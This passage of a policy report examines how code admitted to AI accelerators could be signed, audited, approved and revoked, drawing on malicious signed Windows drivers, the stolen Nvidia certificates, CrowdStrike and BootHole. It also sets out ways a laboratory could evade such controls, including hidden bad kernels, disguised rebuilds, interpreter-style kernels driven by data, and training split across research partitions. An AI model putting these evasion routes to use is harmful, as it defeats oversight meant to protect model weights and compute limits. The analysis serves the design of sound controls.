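Hand-written assembly doesn't fit the scheme as well. Some developers write the fastest routines directly in a chip's own instructions, so a compiler pass that works on PTX doesn't process them. The service could still assemble and sign such code, but the signature would show only where the code came from. An approval body could send these kernels to a machine-code validator or approve them one at a time by hash. There should be few enough of them for that, though they are often the ones a laboratory uses most.

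Ready-made vendor libraries also need a policy. The service could recompile them from the PTX they contain, which would apply the memory limits but might produce slower code than Nvidia's own machine code, or the approval body could list the vendor's binaries by hash and accept them without the limits.

### Compiling kernels while a job runs

torch.compile generates fused kernels while a job is running, so the job needs quick access to the signing compiler. The SL5 draft's weight enclaves have no outside connection, so the compiler would have to run inside them. Even then, kernels compiled there would be hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that all code in an enclave pass testing before deployment.

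PyTorch would send the PTX for each new kernel to this service instead of to the driver. If the service had the signed kernel in its cache, it would return it. Otherwise, it would apply the memory limits to the PTX, compile it, sign the binary and return it. The accelerator would not run anything that the driver had compiled itself.

A laboratory defending its own weights could run the signing service on an ordinary locked-down server. If the rule is meant to bind the laboratory itself, the service holds, on the laboratory's premises, a key that the laboratory would like to have. The service would then need something like the tamper-responding enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose for accelerators, although one service could cover many thousands of chips.

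The added delay depends mostly on how the service isolates its builds. Take a job that needs 500 kernels, and assume the following:

- Compiling a kernel takes three seconds with or without signing, so this is not part of the added delay.
- Starting a fresh isolated environment takes two seconds for each kernel that is not in the cache.
- Sending, hashing, signing and verifying take 20 milliseconds per kernel.

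| Kernels already in the cache | Added delay, one request at a time | Added delay, 50 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 90% | Just under 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| All | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The first column is more likely for a program that discovers each kernel it needs only when it reaches that point in its run. Compiling 500 kernels one at a time would take 25 minutes anyway, so signing would make the first start of a new model about two-thirds longer. The service could avoid most of the added time by preparing empty environments in advance, cutting the uncached figure to about 10 seconds. Running a Honeycomb-style check on every kernel would add 15 seconds.

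Accelerators in one job mostly run the same kernels, so the service should compile each kernel once and send that copy to every accelerator that needs it. Later runs could reuse the cached kernels, so a researcher who changes one function in a model would need only a few new ones.

For the earlier cluster of 10,000 accelerators, which costs $20,000 an hour, the 17-minute delay would waste about $5,600 on the first run. Guardian's 9% slowdown would cost $1,800 an hour, or about $1.3 million over a 30-day training run.

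## Letting vendors and laboratories sign their own code

A signing service has to compile every kernel before the kernel can run, and if the rules are meant to bind a laboratory, someone has to keep the laboratory from getting the service's key. With delegated signing, no outside body has to handle each kernel. A root authority certifies a key that a vendor or laboratory holds, and accelerators then run whatever the holder signs, with no prior review.

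### How a certificate limits a key

1. The laboratory creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the root authority, which checks who the laboratory is and whether it qualifies.
2. The root authority signs a certificate, a short file containing the laboratory's public key and the limits on its use.
3. The laboratory compiles a kernel and signs its hash with the secret key.
4. The host sends the binary, the signature and the certificate to the accelerator.
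5. The accelerator verifies the root authority's signature on the certificate, checks that the limits allow this use, verifies the laboratory's signature on the binary, and loads it.

The root authority makes one decision per certificate, no matter how many kernels the holder then signs. If 40 vendors and laboratories each renewed a certificate every three months, the authority would issue 160 certificates a year. Under a three-of-five rule, that would take 480 signatures, compared with 500,000 new kernels a year in the worked example.

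| Limit | Example | What the accelerator needs to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types | Two named generations | Its own model number |
| Code class | Kernels but not firmware | The route by which the file arrived |
| Cluster size | At most 1,000 accelerators | Reliable information about the other chips in the job |
| Expiry date | Three months after issue | A clock that the owner can't turn back |

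Limits on which chip types and broad classes of code a signer may approve are easy to enforce. A narrower class such as "kernels for running finished models" would restrict little, because an owner can use the same matrix multiplication to train a model.

Cluster size is harder to limit, because an accelerator can't tell by itself how many others are working on the same job. Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors on different accelerators to authenticate one another and coordinate on rules that cover many chips, and a cluster limit would probably need at least those abilities. Their design goals also include accurate timekeeping, which an expiry date requires.

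Accelerators should also refuse any certificate that a laboratory issues to someone else, or at least apply the laboratory's own limits to that certificate. Otherwise the laboratory could create a second key with no limits.

Chip vendors already sign their own firmware in much this way, except that the chip trusts the vendor's key directly, with no root authority above it. To limit that key, a regulator would need the vendor to build chips that trust a different root or require a second signature.

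### Malicious Windows drivers with valid signatures

The longest public record of letting outsiders put trusted code on other people's machines comes from Windows drivers, the programs that connect hardware to the operating system and run with its privileges. Since 2016, new installations of Windows 10 with Secure Boot on have required drivers to carry a valid signature (Brandt, 2023, *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*).

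A publisher could get that signature in two ways. Under the cross-signing programme, which began in the early 2000s, commercial certificate authorities gave publishers certificates that Windows trusted, which the publishers used to sign their own drivers. This was delegated signing without the limits described above. Under the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program, the publisher sends the driver to Microsoft, which checks the publisher's identity, scans the file for malware and looks at compatibility test results before signing the driver with its own key. Microsoft does not mention reading the source code in its description of these checks.

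Attackers got malicious drivers signed through Microsoft's own programme several times. The timeline in Trend Micro's *Hunting for a New Stealthy Universal Rootkit Loader* starts in June 2021 with a driver called Netfilter. According to Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021), Netfilter let players in China fake their location in online games. In October 2021 the security company Bitdefender disclosed FiveSys, which stole gamers' credentials.

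More serious cases followed. In December 2022, Sophos (2022) reported that attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware group had used a Microsoft-signed driver built to attack security software. Sophos then searched for similar files and found 133 malicious drivers, of which 100 carried Microsoft's signature, 17 carried other companies' signatures and 16 had none. The oldest dated from April 2021, and the oldest with Microsoft's signature from early 2022. Many were variants of one parent driver that the malware's developers had run through packing tools, which disguise a program's contents. They could then submit each variant to Microsoft separately.

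The signing key stayed secure in all of these cases. In 2021 Microsoft found no evidence that its certificate had been exposed, and Microsoft (2022) and Microsoft (2023) traced the later abuse to several developer accounts that had submitted malicious drivers. The vetting failed for both the people behind the accounts and the files they sent.

Oversight after signing was weak too. Microsoft credits the 2023 findings to Sophos, Trend Micro and Cisco, which caught drivers that its own checks had missed, in some cases more than a year after signing. They could do this because the drivers turned up on victims' computers, where security companies collect samples. A kernel that runs only inside a laboratory's data centre would never reach those companies, so an accelerator scheme would need auditors with a right to inspect such kernels.

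Microsoft suspended the accounts each time, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Refining Third-Party Driver Vetting Processes After Signing Malicious Rootkit* (2021) reported that it was tightening its vetting after the first incident. The problem has continued. Symantec's *GodDamn Ransomware* (2026) describes an attack in May and June 2026 that used PoisonX, a driver that appears to be malicious by design but has Microsoft's signature. Another security company first documented the driver in April, according to SC Media's *GodDamn ransomware deploys PoisonX driver to kill EDR*.

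The comparison fits accelerators in one important respect. The attackers typically already had administrator rights, so the signature check had to restrain someone who controlled the machine, as a check on a laboratory would. The comparison fits less well on identity, because Microsoft deals with a great many small publishers, and a suspended one may be able to return under another name. An accelerator scheme would probably certify a few dozen well-known organisations, which would be much easier to vet.

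### Microsoft's retreat from cross-signing

Cross-signing failed in more ways than Microsoft's own programme did. Waxman (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*, says that the certificate authorities vetted publishers to varying degrees and gave no assurance about the code. Publishers also had to protect their own secret keys, some of which were stolen.

Microsoft closed the programme in 2021, and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers. Windows began to withdraw that trust with the April 2026 update. By default, current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 will load only drivers that Microsoft has signed itself, plus an allowlist of reputable older ones. Microsoft chose the older drivers partly from two years of data on billions of driver loads.

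The change starts in an evaluation mode that records violations but blocks nothing. Enforcement begins only after a Windows 11 machine has run for 100 hours and restarted three times without loading a driver that the new rule would refuse. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that a single violation resets both counters, so a machine that regularly uses an old driver may never reach enforcement. An owner can also remove the policy by turning off Secure Boot and deleting the policy's files.

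Microsoft kept a form of delegated signing for companies with drivers that are too confidential to send to Microsoft or that are used only internally. Waxman says these companies can now sign such drivers themselves, but only for machines whose Secure Boot keys they control. A laboratory protecting its own weights is in almost the same position, because its kernels are secret and it fully controls the hardware. But the exception would not constrain that laboratory, because it rests on the owner's authority over its own computers.

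### The stolen Nvidia certificates

The clearest case of a vendor losing control of its signing keys involves Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators. Nvidia learned on 23 February 2022 that intruders had entered its network, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ then published some of the stolen data, including two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first malware with Nvidia's signature appeared one day after the leak.

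Both certificates had expired. NVIDIA (2022) gives their dates as September 2011 to September 2014 and 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. Windows normally uses a timestamp, a trusted record of when software was signed, so that software signed before its certificate expired keeps working. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Nvidia's newer certificate met that cutoff by two days. Windows could therefore accept a driver signed in 2022 with a key whose certificate had expired years earlier.

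Nvidia failed to keep its keys secure, and the exception made the stolen keys usable in an attack. Its vetting played no part. The theft shows that a company with a great deal to lose can fail to protect old keys. It is not evidence that anyone could install false firmware on an accelerator, because the certificates were for Windows software and Nvidia's GPUs use separate keys to check firmware.

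An accelerator could enforce certificate expiry and still run old kernels if an independent log recorded when the laboratory signed each one. The accelerator would accept a kernel logged while the certificate was valid and refuse one logged later. A thief with an expired key could still sign kernels, but could not get a log entry dated before the expiry.

### Controls on the holder of a key

A hardware security module can sign files without releasing the secret key. If Nvidia had created its keys in such modules and never exported them, copying files from its network would not have let anyone sign malware with those keys. The module could also destroy a key when its certificate expires. An intruder who takes over a computer authorized to use the module can still get files signed until they lose access, so a laboratory might require a second employee to approve unusual requests.

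A quota limits the damage from such an intruder. Suppose a laboratory normally signs 2,000 kernels a day and its module stops at 2,500. The intruder can sign 500 kernels before legitimate work starts to fail and someone investigates. The module has to count binaries rather than signatures, because one signature can cover a list of thousands. The laboratory would also need a way to raise the limit for a large release, such as the 31,000 binaries estimated for Nvidia's two main libraries.

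Neither control restrains the laboratory, which is entitled to use the module and may need only one forbidden kernel. To restrain it, the root authority would have to know everything the laboratory signs. The authority could require proof that each kernel's salted hash is in an independent log, and accelerators would refuse kernels without that proof. A Merkle tree would keep the proof to a few hundred bytes. The laboratory would keep each kernel's binary and source under seal until an audit.

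The laboratory has to log each kernel before loading it. If it were allowed to report kernels after running them, it could leave out the ones it wanted to hide. Auditors should also choose which kernels to check after the log entries are fixed, using random numbers that the laboratory can't predict. Otherwise, the laboratory could put anything in the kernels it knew they would skip.

### What random audits would catch

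If auditors examine a fraction *a* of the signed kernels and recognise a bad one with probability *d*, they catch each bad kernel with probability *a* × *d*. For *n* bad kernels, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *ad*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If there are 20 bad kernels and auditors examine 5% of all signed kernels and recognise every bad one they examine, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If they miss half of the bad kernels they examine, it falls to 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%.

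| Bad kernels signed | Audits recognise all | Audits miss half | Audits miss nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

The assumption that half would be missed is not pessimistic. RESOLVE's repeated runs missed about a third of the planted faults, many of them harmless, and nobody had tried to hide them. A kernel that leaks weights through the order of its additions would be much harder to spot.

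The formula also treats each miss as independent, which overstates the chance of detection. A laboratory would probably use the same trick in all 20 kernels, and a method that can't detect it in one won't detect it in the others. If there is an even chance that the auditors' method can detect the trick at all, the overall chance is half of 64%, or 32%, and it can't exceed 50% however many bad kernels the laboratory signs.

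A 5% sample of 2,000 kernels a day is 100 audits, which would occupy about 13 people if each audit took an hour, or 100 people if each took a full day. If a tenth of the kernels contain new logic and the rest are recompiled old code, the same 100 audits could cover half of the new ones. That would raise the chance of picking a single bad kernel with new logic from 5% to 50%. Laboratories would then have a reason to pass off new logic as a rebuild, so auditors would still have to check some of the kernels submitted as rebuilds.

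Finding one bad kernel may help auditors find others. Sophos's analysts recognised that many drivers came from a single parent, and auditors with the full log could search it for related kernels in the same way.

Like delayed disclosure, an after-the-fact audit comes too late to prevent harm, so it works mainly by deterrence, which depends on the penalty. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from breaking a rule. If the chance of detection is 64%, a penalty of about $16 million cancels the expected gain. At 40%, the penalty must be $25 million. If the company needs only one bad kernel and audits miss half of the bad kernels they examine, the chance is 2.5% and the penalty must be $400 million. Even that would deter the company less if it expected to avoid paying or to have collapsed by then.

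A regulator could also refuse to renew a certificate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an accelerator's periodic licence could depend on auditors receiving evidence of compliant use. Renewal of a three-month certificate could depend on similar evidence, and a regulator could renew it with a smaller cluster limit instead of refusing outright. Withdrawing the certificate would stop all of a laboratory's new kernels, which a regulator may hesitate to do to a large employer. ThreatDown thought that Microsoft might be reluctant to block even Nvidia's stolen certificates, because that could stop legitimate Nvidia drivers from loading.

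### When self-approval is enough

Delegated signing has a strong practical case. A laboratory can sign a kernel in a fraction of a second, so researchers and AI agents don't wait for a reviewer, even when a compiler update changes every hash. The code also stays on the premises. With a 5% audit, outsiders see only that share of the kernels and can inspect them on site.

Self-signing is close to ideal for a laboratory protecting its own weights. The remaining dangers are theft of the key and a dishonest employee, which hardware security modules, signing quotas and internal audits address.

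The objection to self-approval is that it does not bind a laboratory, which can always sign a forbidden kernel. The controls above expose or discourage this, but none makes it impossible.

Unlike a certified laboratory that owns its accelerators, a certified vendor signs code for chips that its customers hold. A customer who wanted to run a forbidden kernel would have to persuade the vendor to sign it, and the vendor would risk losing its certificate and its other customers. This protection is absent when the vendor runs large models on its own chips, as Google does.

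Under domestic regulation, self-approval with audits could work tolerably well. A government can license a laboratory, require it to keep records, send inspectors, fine it and prosecute managers who lie. Employees can report cheating to an authority with the power to act. Petrie and Aarne add that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how their customers use accelerators. A cloud provider knows how many of its accelerators a laboratory is using, and could keep the laboratory's signing log. Laboratories that own their data centres would need some other independent party.

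Most of this support would be missing between rival states. Petrie and Aarne note that there may be no entity that all sides would trust with such a deep view of their AI programmes. A government that certifies its own laboratories could order one to sign a forbidden kernel, keep the auditors away from it and report a clean result. No court could fine that government, and the other side's main remedy would be to leave the agreement. Rivals could demand to audit each other's samples, but they would then see each other's secret kernels, which delegation was supposed to prevent.

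The parties might still accept delegated signing for clusters too small to matter under the agreement. Each state could let its laboratories sign any code for up to, say, 1,000 accelerators, provided that hardware both sides trusted enforced the limit. Larger clusters would need approval from someone other than the owner's government.

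## Setting approval times without stalling research

When someone other than the owner approves code, the owner has to wait. Existing approval systems take from a few minutes to more than a year, and the fast ones are fast mainly because they check very little.

### How long existing systems take

Apple runs one approval system with human reviewers and one that is automated. In the automated one, called notarization, developers who distribute Mac programs outside Apple's store submit them to be scanned for malicious content and faulty code signatures. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* says the scan usually takes less than an hour. In a 2021 talk, Apple committed to finishing 98% of submissions within 15 minutes and said most took under five.

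Apple's notarization scans only the file that the developer uploads, and it doesn't test whether the program does what the developer claims. A developer can also declare that a Mac program will compile code while it runs, as PyTorch does with fused kernels, and the scan can't examine that code because it doesn't exist yet.

Some submissions take much longer. Replying to the Apple forum post *First-time notarization submissions stuck "In Progress" for 72+ hours*, a support engineer said that the service occasionally holds uploads for in-depth analysis, and that delays should become rarer as the system learns to recognise a developer's programs. A new laboratory, or one with an unusual kind of kernel, might face similar delays at first.

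Apple's store also uses human reviewers. According to *App Review*, Apple reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. The *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and 2,093,244 rejections. If each submission took a reviewer an hour, and reviewers worked six hours a day for 250 days a year, Apple would need about 6,100 of them. Apple handles this volume partly by using software to pick out suspicious changes for people to examine.

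App Store review mostly catches unfinished work, since about 65% of the rejected submissions broke the performance rules, which cover crashes and incomplete apps. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that only about 22,000 submissions, or 1% of the rejections, had hidden or undocumented features. Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed their behaviour after approval, so in a one-day review it clearly misses some dishonest developers or can't predict what they will do later.

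A 90% target would also feel slower to a laboratory than to an app developer, because a job cannot run until all of its kernels are approved. If each review independently had a 10% chance of taking more than a day, a job with ten new kernels would have a 65% chance of waiting more than a day.

### The queue for cryptographic modules

A closer parallel to firmware review is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the United States and Canada run together. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its results to the government. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, government reviewers then send comments to the laboratory until they have no more objections.

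The government stage has often taken about a year, most of it spent waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Amazon module that spent at least 377 days on the list from May 2025. It waited 329 days for its review to begin, then spent 25 days in review and another 23 settling the comments. An Intel module that sec-certs also tracked spent 250 of its 341 days waiting.

Earlier applicants fared worse. The programme began accepting modules under its current standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. By February 2024 only 19 had passed, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then started issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* says these lasted two years instead of the usual five. An approval body with a long queue of kernels would face the same pressure to lower its standard,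 and short certificates would bring the same code back for review sooner.

The wait for a reviewer now seems much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 has 181 modules, 173 of them shown with their status:

| Status | Modules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | 69 | Government reviewers |
| Answering reviewers' comments | 51 | Testing laboratory |
| Answers back with reviewers | 20 | Government reviewers |
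| Waiting for a review to start | 13 | Government reviewers |
| Correcting the submission after a first screening | 13 | Testing laboratory |
| Final checks | 4 | Both |
| Waiting for payment | 3 | Vendor or laboratory |

Nine of the 13 modules waiting for a review had been waiting for less than a month. More than a third of the modules on the list were waiting for a testing laboratory, so hiring more government reviewers would speed up only part of the process. An approval body that reported only its own reviewers' speed could make the wait look shorter than it was.

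Six months is still a realistic expectation for validating a cryptographic module. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and hoped for validation by the end of the year. On 26 November the reviewers were considering the laboratory's answers to their comments. NIST (2026) says that innovation is outpacing the capacity of vendors, laboratories and validation authorities. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to automate more of the work, so that organisations can run tests with standard tools and send the results straight to NIST.

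### How many reviewers 2,000 kernels a day would need

The worked example has 2,000 new kernel binaries every working day. Assume that a manual review takes one hour and that a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews and the rest on meetings, reports and questions from submitters.

| Share that automated checks clear | Manual reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 334 |
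| 90% | 200 | 34 |
| 99% | 20 | 4 |

Approval times therefore depend far more on the share of code that automated checks can clear than on how quickly people read the rest. KernelArmor's results suggest that the checks could clear 90% of mature code, but that this figure is very optimistic for experimental code.

A small shortage of reviewers does little harm in the first two weeks, which may be why review queues get so long before anyone acts. With 30 reviewers and 90% automatic clearance, the body completes 180 of the 200 manual reviews that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 50 working days it reaches 1,000 kernels, or about 5.6 days of work. After a working year it reaches 5,000, and a new submission waits more than five weeks.

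Hiring exactly 34 reviewers isn't enough either, because they can do 204 reviews a day, only four more than the usual load. Suppose a release of Nvidia's libraries added 31,000 binaries and 10% of them needed a manual review. Thirty-four reviewers would take 775 working days, or about three years, to clear the extra 3,100. Forty reviewers would take 78 working days, and 50 would take 31.

#### Little's law

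Queues like these follow a simple rule that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. In a queue that is stable over the long run, the average number of items in the system, *L*, equals the average arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the average time each item spends there, *W*:

*L* = λ × *W*

If 200 kernels a day need manual review and the body wants to answer in two days on average, it can't have more than 400 pending on average. Outsiders can also use this rule to check a body's claims. If a body claims to answer in two days but receives 200 kernels a day and has 1,000 pending, the true average is about five days.

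If 300 firmware images a year each took as long as the Amazon module did, the body would have about 310 in process at any time. A vendor that updates its firmware every three months would have released four newer versions before the first one was approved.

Little's law holds whatever order the reviewers work in. If all reviews take about the same time, moving urgent kernels to the front of the queue makes the other kernels wait longer and leaves the average wait unchanged.

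#### What false alarms cost

A false alarm occurs when an automated check flags a harmless kernel. Suppose that two of the 2,000 daily submissions hide something, and that the check catches both but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then get about 102 flagged kernels a day, 100 of them harmless, and reviewing them all would take 17 people. Each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate would add 20 hours of review a day, which is work for more than three reviewers.

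Reviewers who clear 50 harmless kernels for every bad one will probably start to skim, and may then miss bad kernels designed to look harmless. Making the automated check less sensitive would reduce their workload, but it would also let more bad kernels through without human review.

False alarms also slow the laboratory's research. If the check wrongly flags one honest kernel in 1,000, a job that needs 500 new kernels has a 39% chance of having at least one flagged. Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG include rare false positives and little disruption to development and debugging.

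### Whether submissions will outgrow review

Apple's App Store received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, up 17% from the 7.77 million that MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) reported for 2024. Apple attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools and says its review process scaled to handle the volume.

Kernel submissions could grow much faster than that. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied developers whose output doubled under a mandate to use AI. If kernel developers' output also doubled and all the extra work reached the approval body, it would receive 4,000 submissions a day and need 67 reviewers with 90% cleared automatically. To keep to 34 reviewers, it would have to clear 95% automatically. Each further doubling would require halving the share that people review. After three doublings, 16,000 submissions a day would need 27 reviewers even with 99% cleared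 automatically.

A mandate can double output only once, and some of the extra code may produce no new kernels. AI agents that write kernels by themselves are more of a concern, because a laboratory can add agents much faster than an approval body can train reviewers. Review will tend to lag after each jump in AI capability, because a laboratory can start using a new model the day it comes out, while an approval body should test a new checker before trusting it with approvals. Review may catch up later, since better AI should also improve the automated checks.

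### Sorting submissions by risk

An approval body doesn't have to give every kernel the same review. It could set different targets for different kinds of submission, such as these:

| Submission | Treatment | Reasonable target |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild of approved source with an approved compiler | Automatic, after reproducing the build and repeating the memory check | Minutes |
| New kernel that the automated tools can prove safe | Automatic, with a random sample for human review | Minutes to hours |
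| Security fix | Human review ahead of other work | Same day |
| New kernel that the tools can't handle | Human review | One to three days |
| Firmware update | Human review of the changes | Weeks |
| Experiment that the laboratory may discard | No approval, but only in a research partition | None |

Automatically approving rebuilds would save the most work. If a tenth of the binaries contained new logic and the rest were recompiled old code, the body could clear 1,800 of the 2,000 a day by reproducing them. If its tools then cleared half of the other 200, people would have 100 left to review, which would take 17 reviewers. Any binary that the body can't reproduce should go to the ordinary queue.

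Apple lets developers request an expedited review for a critical bug fix if they include the steps to reproduce the bug. If Apple finds other problems while reviewing a bug fix, it can approve the fix and let the developer address those problems in the next version, unless the problems raise legal or safety concerns. An approval body could do the same when the other problems are already in the running version, because rejecting the fix would leave users with both the bug and those problems.

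Submitters will be tempted to mark everything urgent. Requiring them to demonstrate the flaw they are fixing would help, as would limiting what a priority submission may change. A patch that adds one bounds check is easy to confirm as a fix, but one that rewrites a whole kernel should lose its priority.

### Research partitions

With a research partition, a laboratory would not need approval for the many kernels that AI systems write, try and then discard. How well this works depends on what the admission check is meant to protect.

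The SL5 draft uses a division of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues put everything that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training, inference and fine-tuning, inside the weight enclaves, where only signed code runs. The wider network is also disconnected from the outside world, but the draft allows some code there that hasn't passed full human review. The main example is an AI model that writes and runs its own research experiments. These run on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges, while other software on the wider network still needs authorisation.

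A developer can tune a kernel on random numbers in the wider network and submit only the final version for use on the real model, because the speed of a matrix multiplication depends mostly on the size and format of the matrices. This approach works less well for questions about the model itself, such as whether a lower-precision kernel makes its answers worse. Interpretability research, which examines how a model produces its answers, probably suffers most, because it needs both the real weights and a constant supply of new code.

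The division works in the SL5 draft because unapproved kernels run on confined machines that hold no weights, so nothing they do there can steal the weights.

A rule about research itself has no such advantage. Suppose that a treaty limits the size of training runs. Nobody has examined the kernels in the research partition, so they could be training a model, and only the partition's limits would restrict how much training they do. A partition of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, each running at 40% of a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at ten times that amount of training, which the partition would reach in ten months.

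The owner could also spread one training run over several partitions. Limits on the network between them would make this harder, but not impossible. Thiergart and colleagues themselves speculate that a laboratory could train one model at several sites by carrying updates between them once a day on physical media. The same method could defeat a rule that caps the size of each partition, so that rule would also need to cap each owner's partitions in total.

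Some rules would not allow a partition. A treaty meant to slow the discovery of better training methods would aim to restrict small experiments, because researchers usually try new methods on small models first. The parties would then have to either put every experiment through the admission check, which could keep up only if approval were automatic, or accept that small-scale research continues. The second seems more realistic, since researchers can run small experiments on hardware that has no admission check.

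### How much delay a laboratory could tolerate

A footnote in the flexHEG study gives a rough idea of how much burden AI developers would accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that a significant burden might be a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. These figures measure cost, not delay, but if an idle cluster costs as much as a busy one, they can be converted into idle hours per year.

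| Extra cost | Idle time a year | Number of 15-minute waits | Number of 24-hour waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 hours | 350 | 3 to 4 |
| 2% | 175 hours | 700 | 7 |
| 5% | 438 hours | 1,750 | 18 |
| 20% | 1,752 hours | 7,000 | 73 |

If a whole cluster had to stop for each approval, it could wait for Apple's one-day human review only a few times a year before exceeding the typical 2% tolerance. One wait in the 5.6-day queue, about eight days with a weekend, would use up the whole 2%. Other parts of the system would also count against that 2%, and Guardian's memory limits alone cause a 9% slowdown, which is more than Petrie and Aarne expect regulation to justify.

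Clusters rarely have to stop, though, because they can usually run the old kernel while the new one is under review. In the meantime, they miss the speed that the new kernel would have added. The vLLM updates described earlier made the median model 3% faster over 127 days on H200 chips. If the gains came evenly, a cluster running about six to twelve weeks behind would be 1–2% slower. A laboratory serving a finished model could probably tolerate a review that takes weeks, except when an update brings an unusually large gain.

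Researchers can tolerate much less delay. In an eight-hour day, 1% is about five minutes and 5% is 24 minutes, so five waits of five minutes each would exceed the slowdown that regulation might justify. Some researchers can do other work while they wait, but anyone debugging a kernel needs to see the result of one change before choosing the next. Approval for this kind of work has to take seconds, or the work has to happen in a partition.

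A monetary estimate of delay may also understate the harm to a laboratory that is racing competitors. A laboratory willing to pay 5% more for its chips might still refuse to fall a month behind a rival that needs no approval. Laboratories would probably tolerate more delay if the rule applied to all the main competitors.

### CrowdStrike and changes that bypass review

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Its Falcon software includes a driver that runs inside the operating system, and CrowdStrike put each new version of that driver through Microsoft's certification. But attackers change their methods far more often than a company can certify drivers, so CrowdStrike designed the driver to read separate content files that defined what to look for. CrowdStrike could send customers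 new files several times a day.

The July update was one of these files. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024, the file called for a comparison with a 21st input value, but the driver had only 20. The driver read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking content files had a bug and passed the file. Microsoft had certified the driver, which already lacked the necessary bounds check, but not the new file that triggered the failure.

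A slow approval process for kernels would encourage laboratories to submit one general kernel that reads a list of operations from memory and carries them out. Once it had approval, researchers could change its behaviour as often as they liked by changing the list, without waiting for another review. It would run more slowly than a specialised kernel. A memory check like Honeycomb's could pass it, since it might stay within its assigned memory regions whatever the list told it to do.

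An approval body could require submitters to declare any input that selects which operations a kernel performs, and treat changes to that input as new code. It could also send human reviewers every kernel whose control flow depends on the data, since SentryWard can't handle those. This would add to the false alarms by flagging some legitimate kernels, including those that route text through mixture-of-experts models.

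Firmware has the same weakness, because vendors often keep settings such as power limits in tables that the firmware reads. The approval should cover those tables as well as the code. The body could approve urgent updates quickly but let them run on only 1% of devices for the first day. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its content files after the crash. A staged release takes no extra reviewer time and can catch failures that reviewers miss, though it won't reveal a hidden function that stays inactive on the first day.

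## Withdrawing approvals and handling emergencies

An approval that was sound when granted can become wrong later. Someone may find a flaw in the code or steal the key that signed it. The parties to an agreement may change the rules to forbid a kernel they once permitted. A vendor may stop supporting a product, leaving new flaws unfixed. Revocation means withdrawing the approval so that devices stop accepting the code or key, and there are four main ways to do it.

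| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | The device refuses any hash or certificate on a signed list | The owner withholds the latest list, the storage fills up, or nobody knows about a bad file |
| Expiring approval | The device refuses code after a set date unless someone renews the approval | The owner turns back the clock, or a late renewal stops sound code |
| Minimum version number | The device refuses any version below a stored number | Code older than the scheme has no number, and the device can't return to an earlier release |
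| Key replacement | The device stops trusting the old key and everything it signed | A device that drops the old key before it has the new one refuses everything |

PC makers and software companies have used all of these to protect the software that starts a computer, and most of the failures in the table have happened to them.

### BootHole and the move to version numbers

In July 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a set of flaws in GRUB 2, the bootloader that shim starts on most Linux systems. An attacker could use them to run unsigned code during start-up even with Secure Boot on.

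Many companies had signed their own builds of GRUB and shim. Blocking the vulnerable ones took three certificates and 150 hashes, according to *SBAT.md*, a shim project design document. These filled 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically set aside for the deny list. With earlier entries, the list came to almost 15 kilobytes, leaving room for only one more event as large as this one. Testing also took a long time. Eclypsium's *Boothole How it Started How Its Going* (2021) described the industry's response as still under way in April 2021, nine months after the disclosure.

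The shim developers and Microsoft then designed Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which blocks versions instead of files. The signed part of each binary names its component and gives a generation number, which goes up with each security fix. The PC stores the lowest number it will accept for each component. If a flaw affects every GRUB at generation 3, the maintainers release generation 4 and raise the stored minimum to 4. This blocks all older builds, however many companies signed them, and takes up no extra space.

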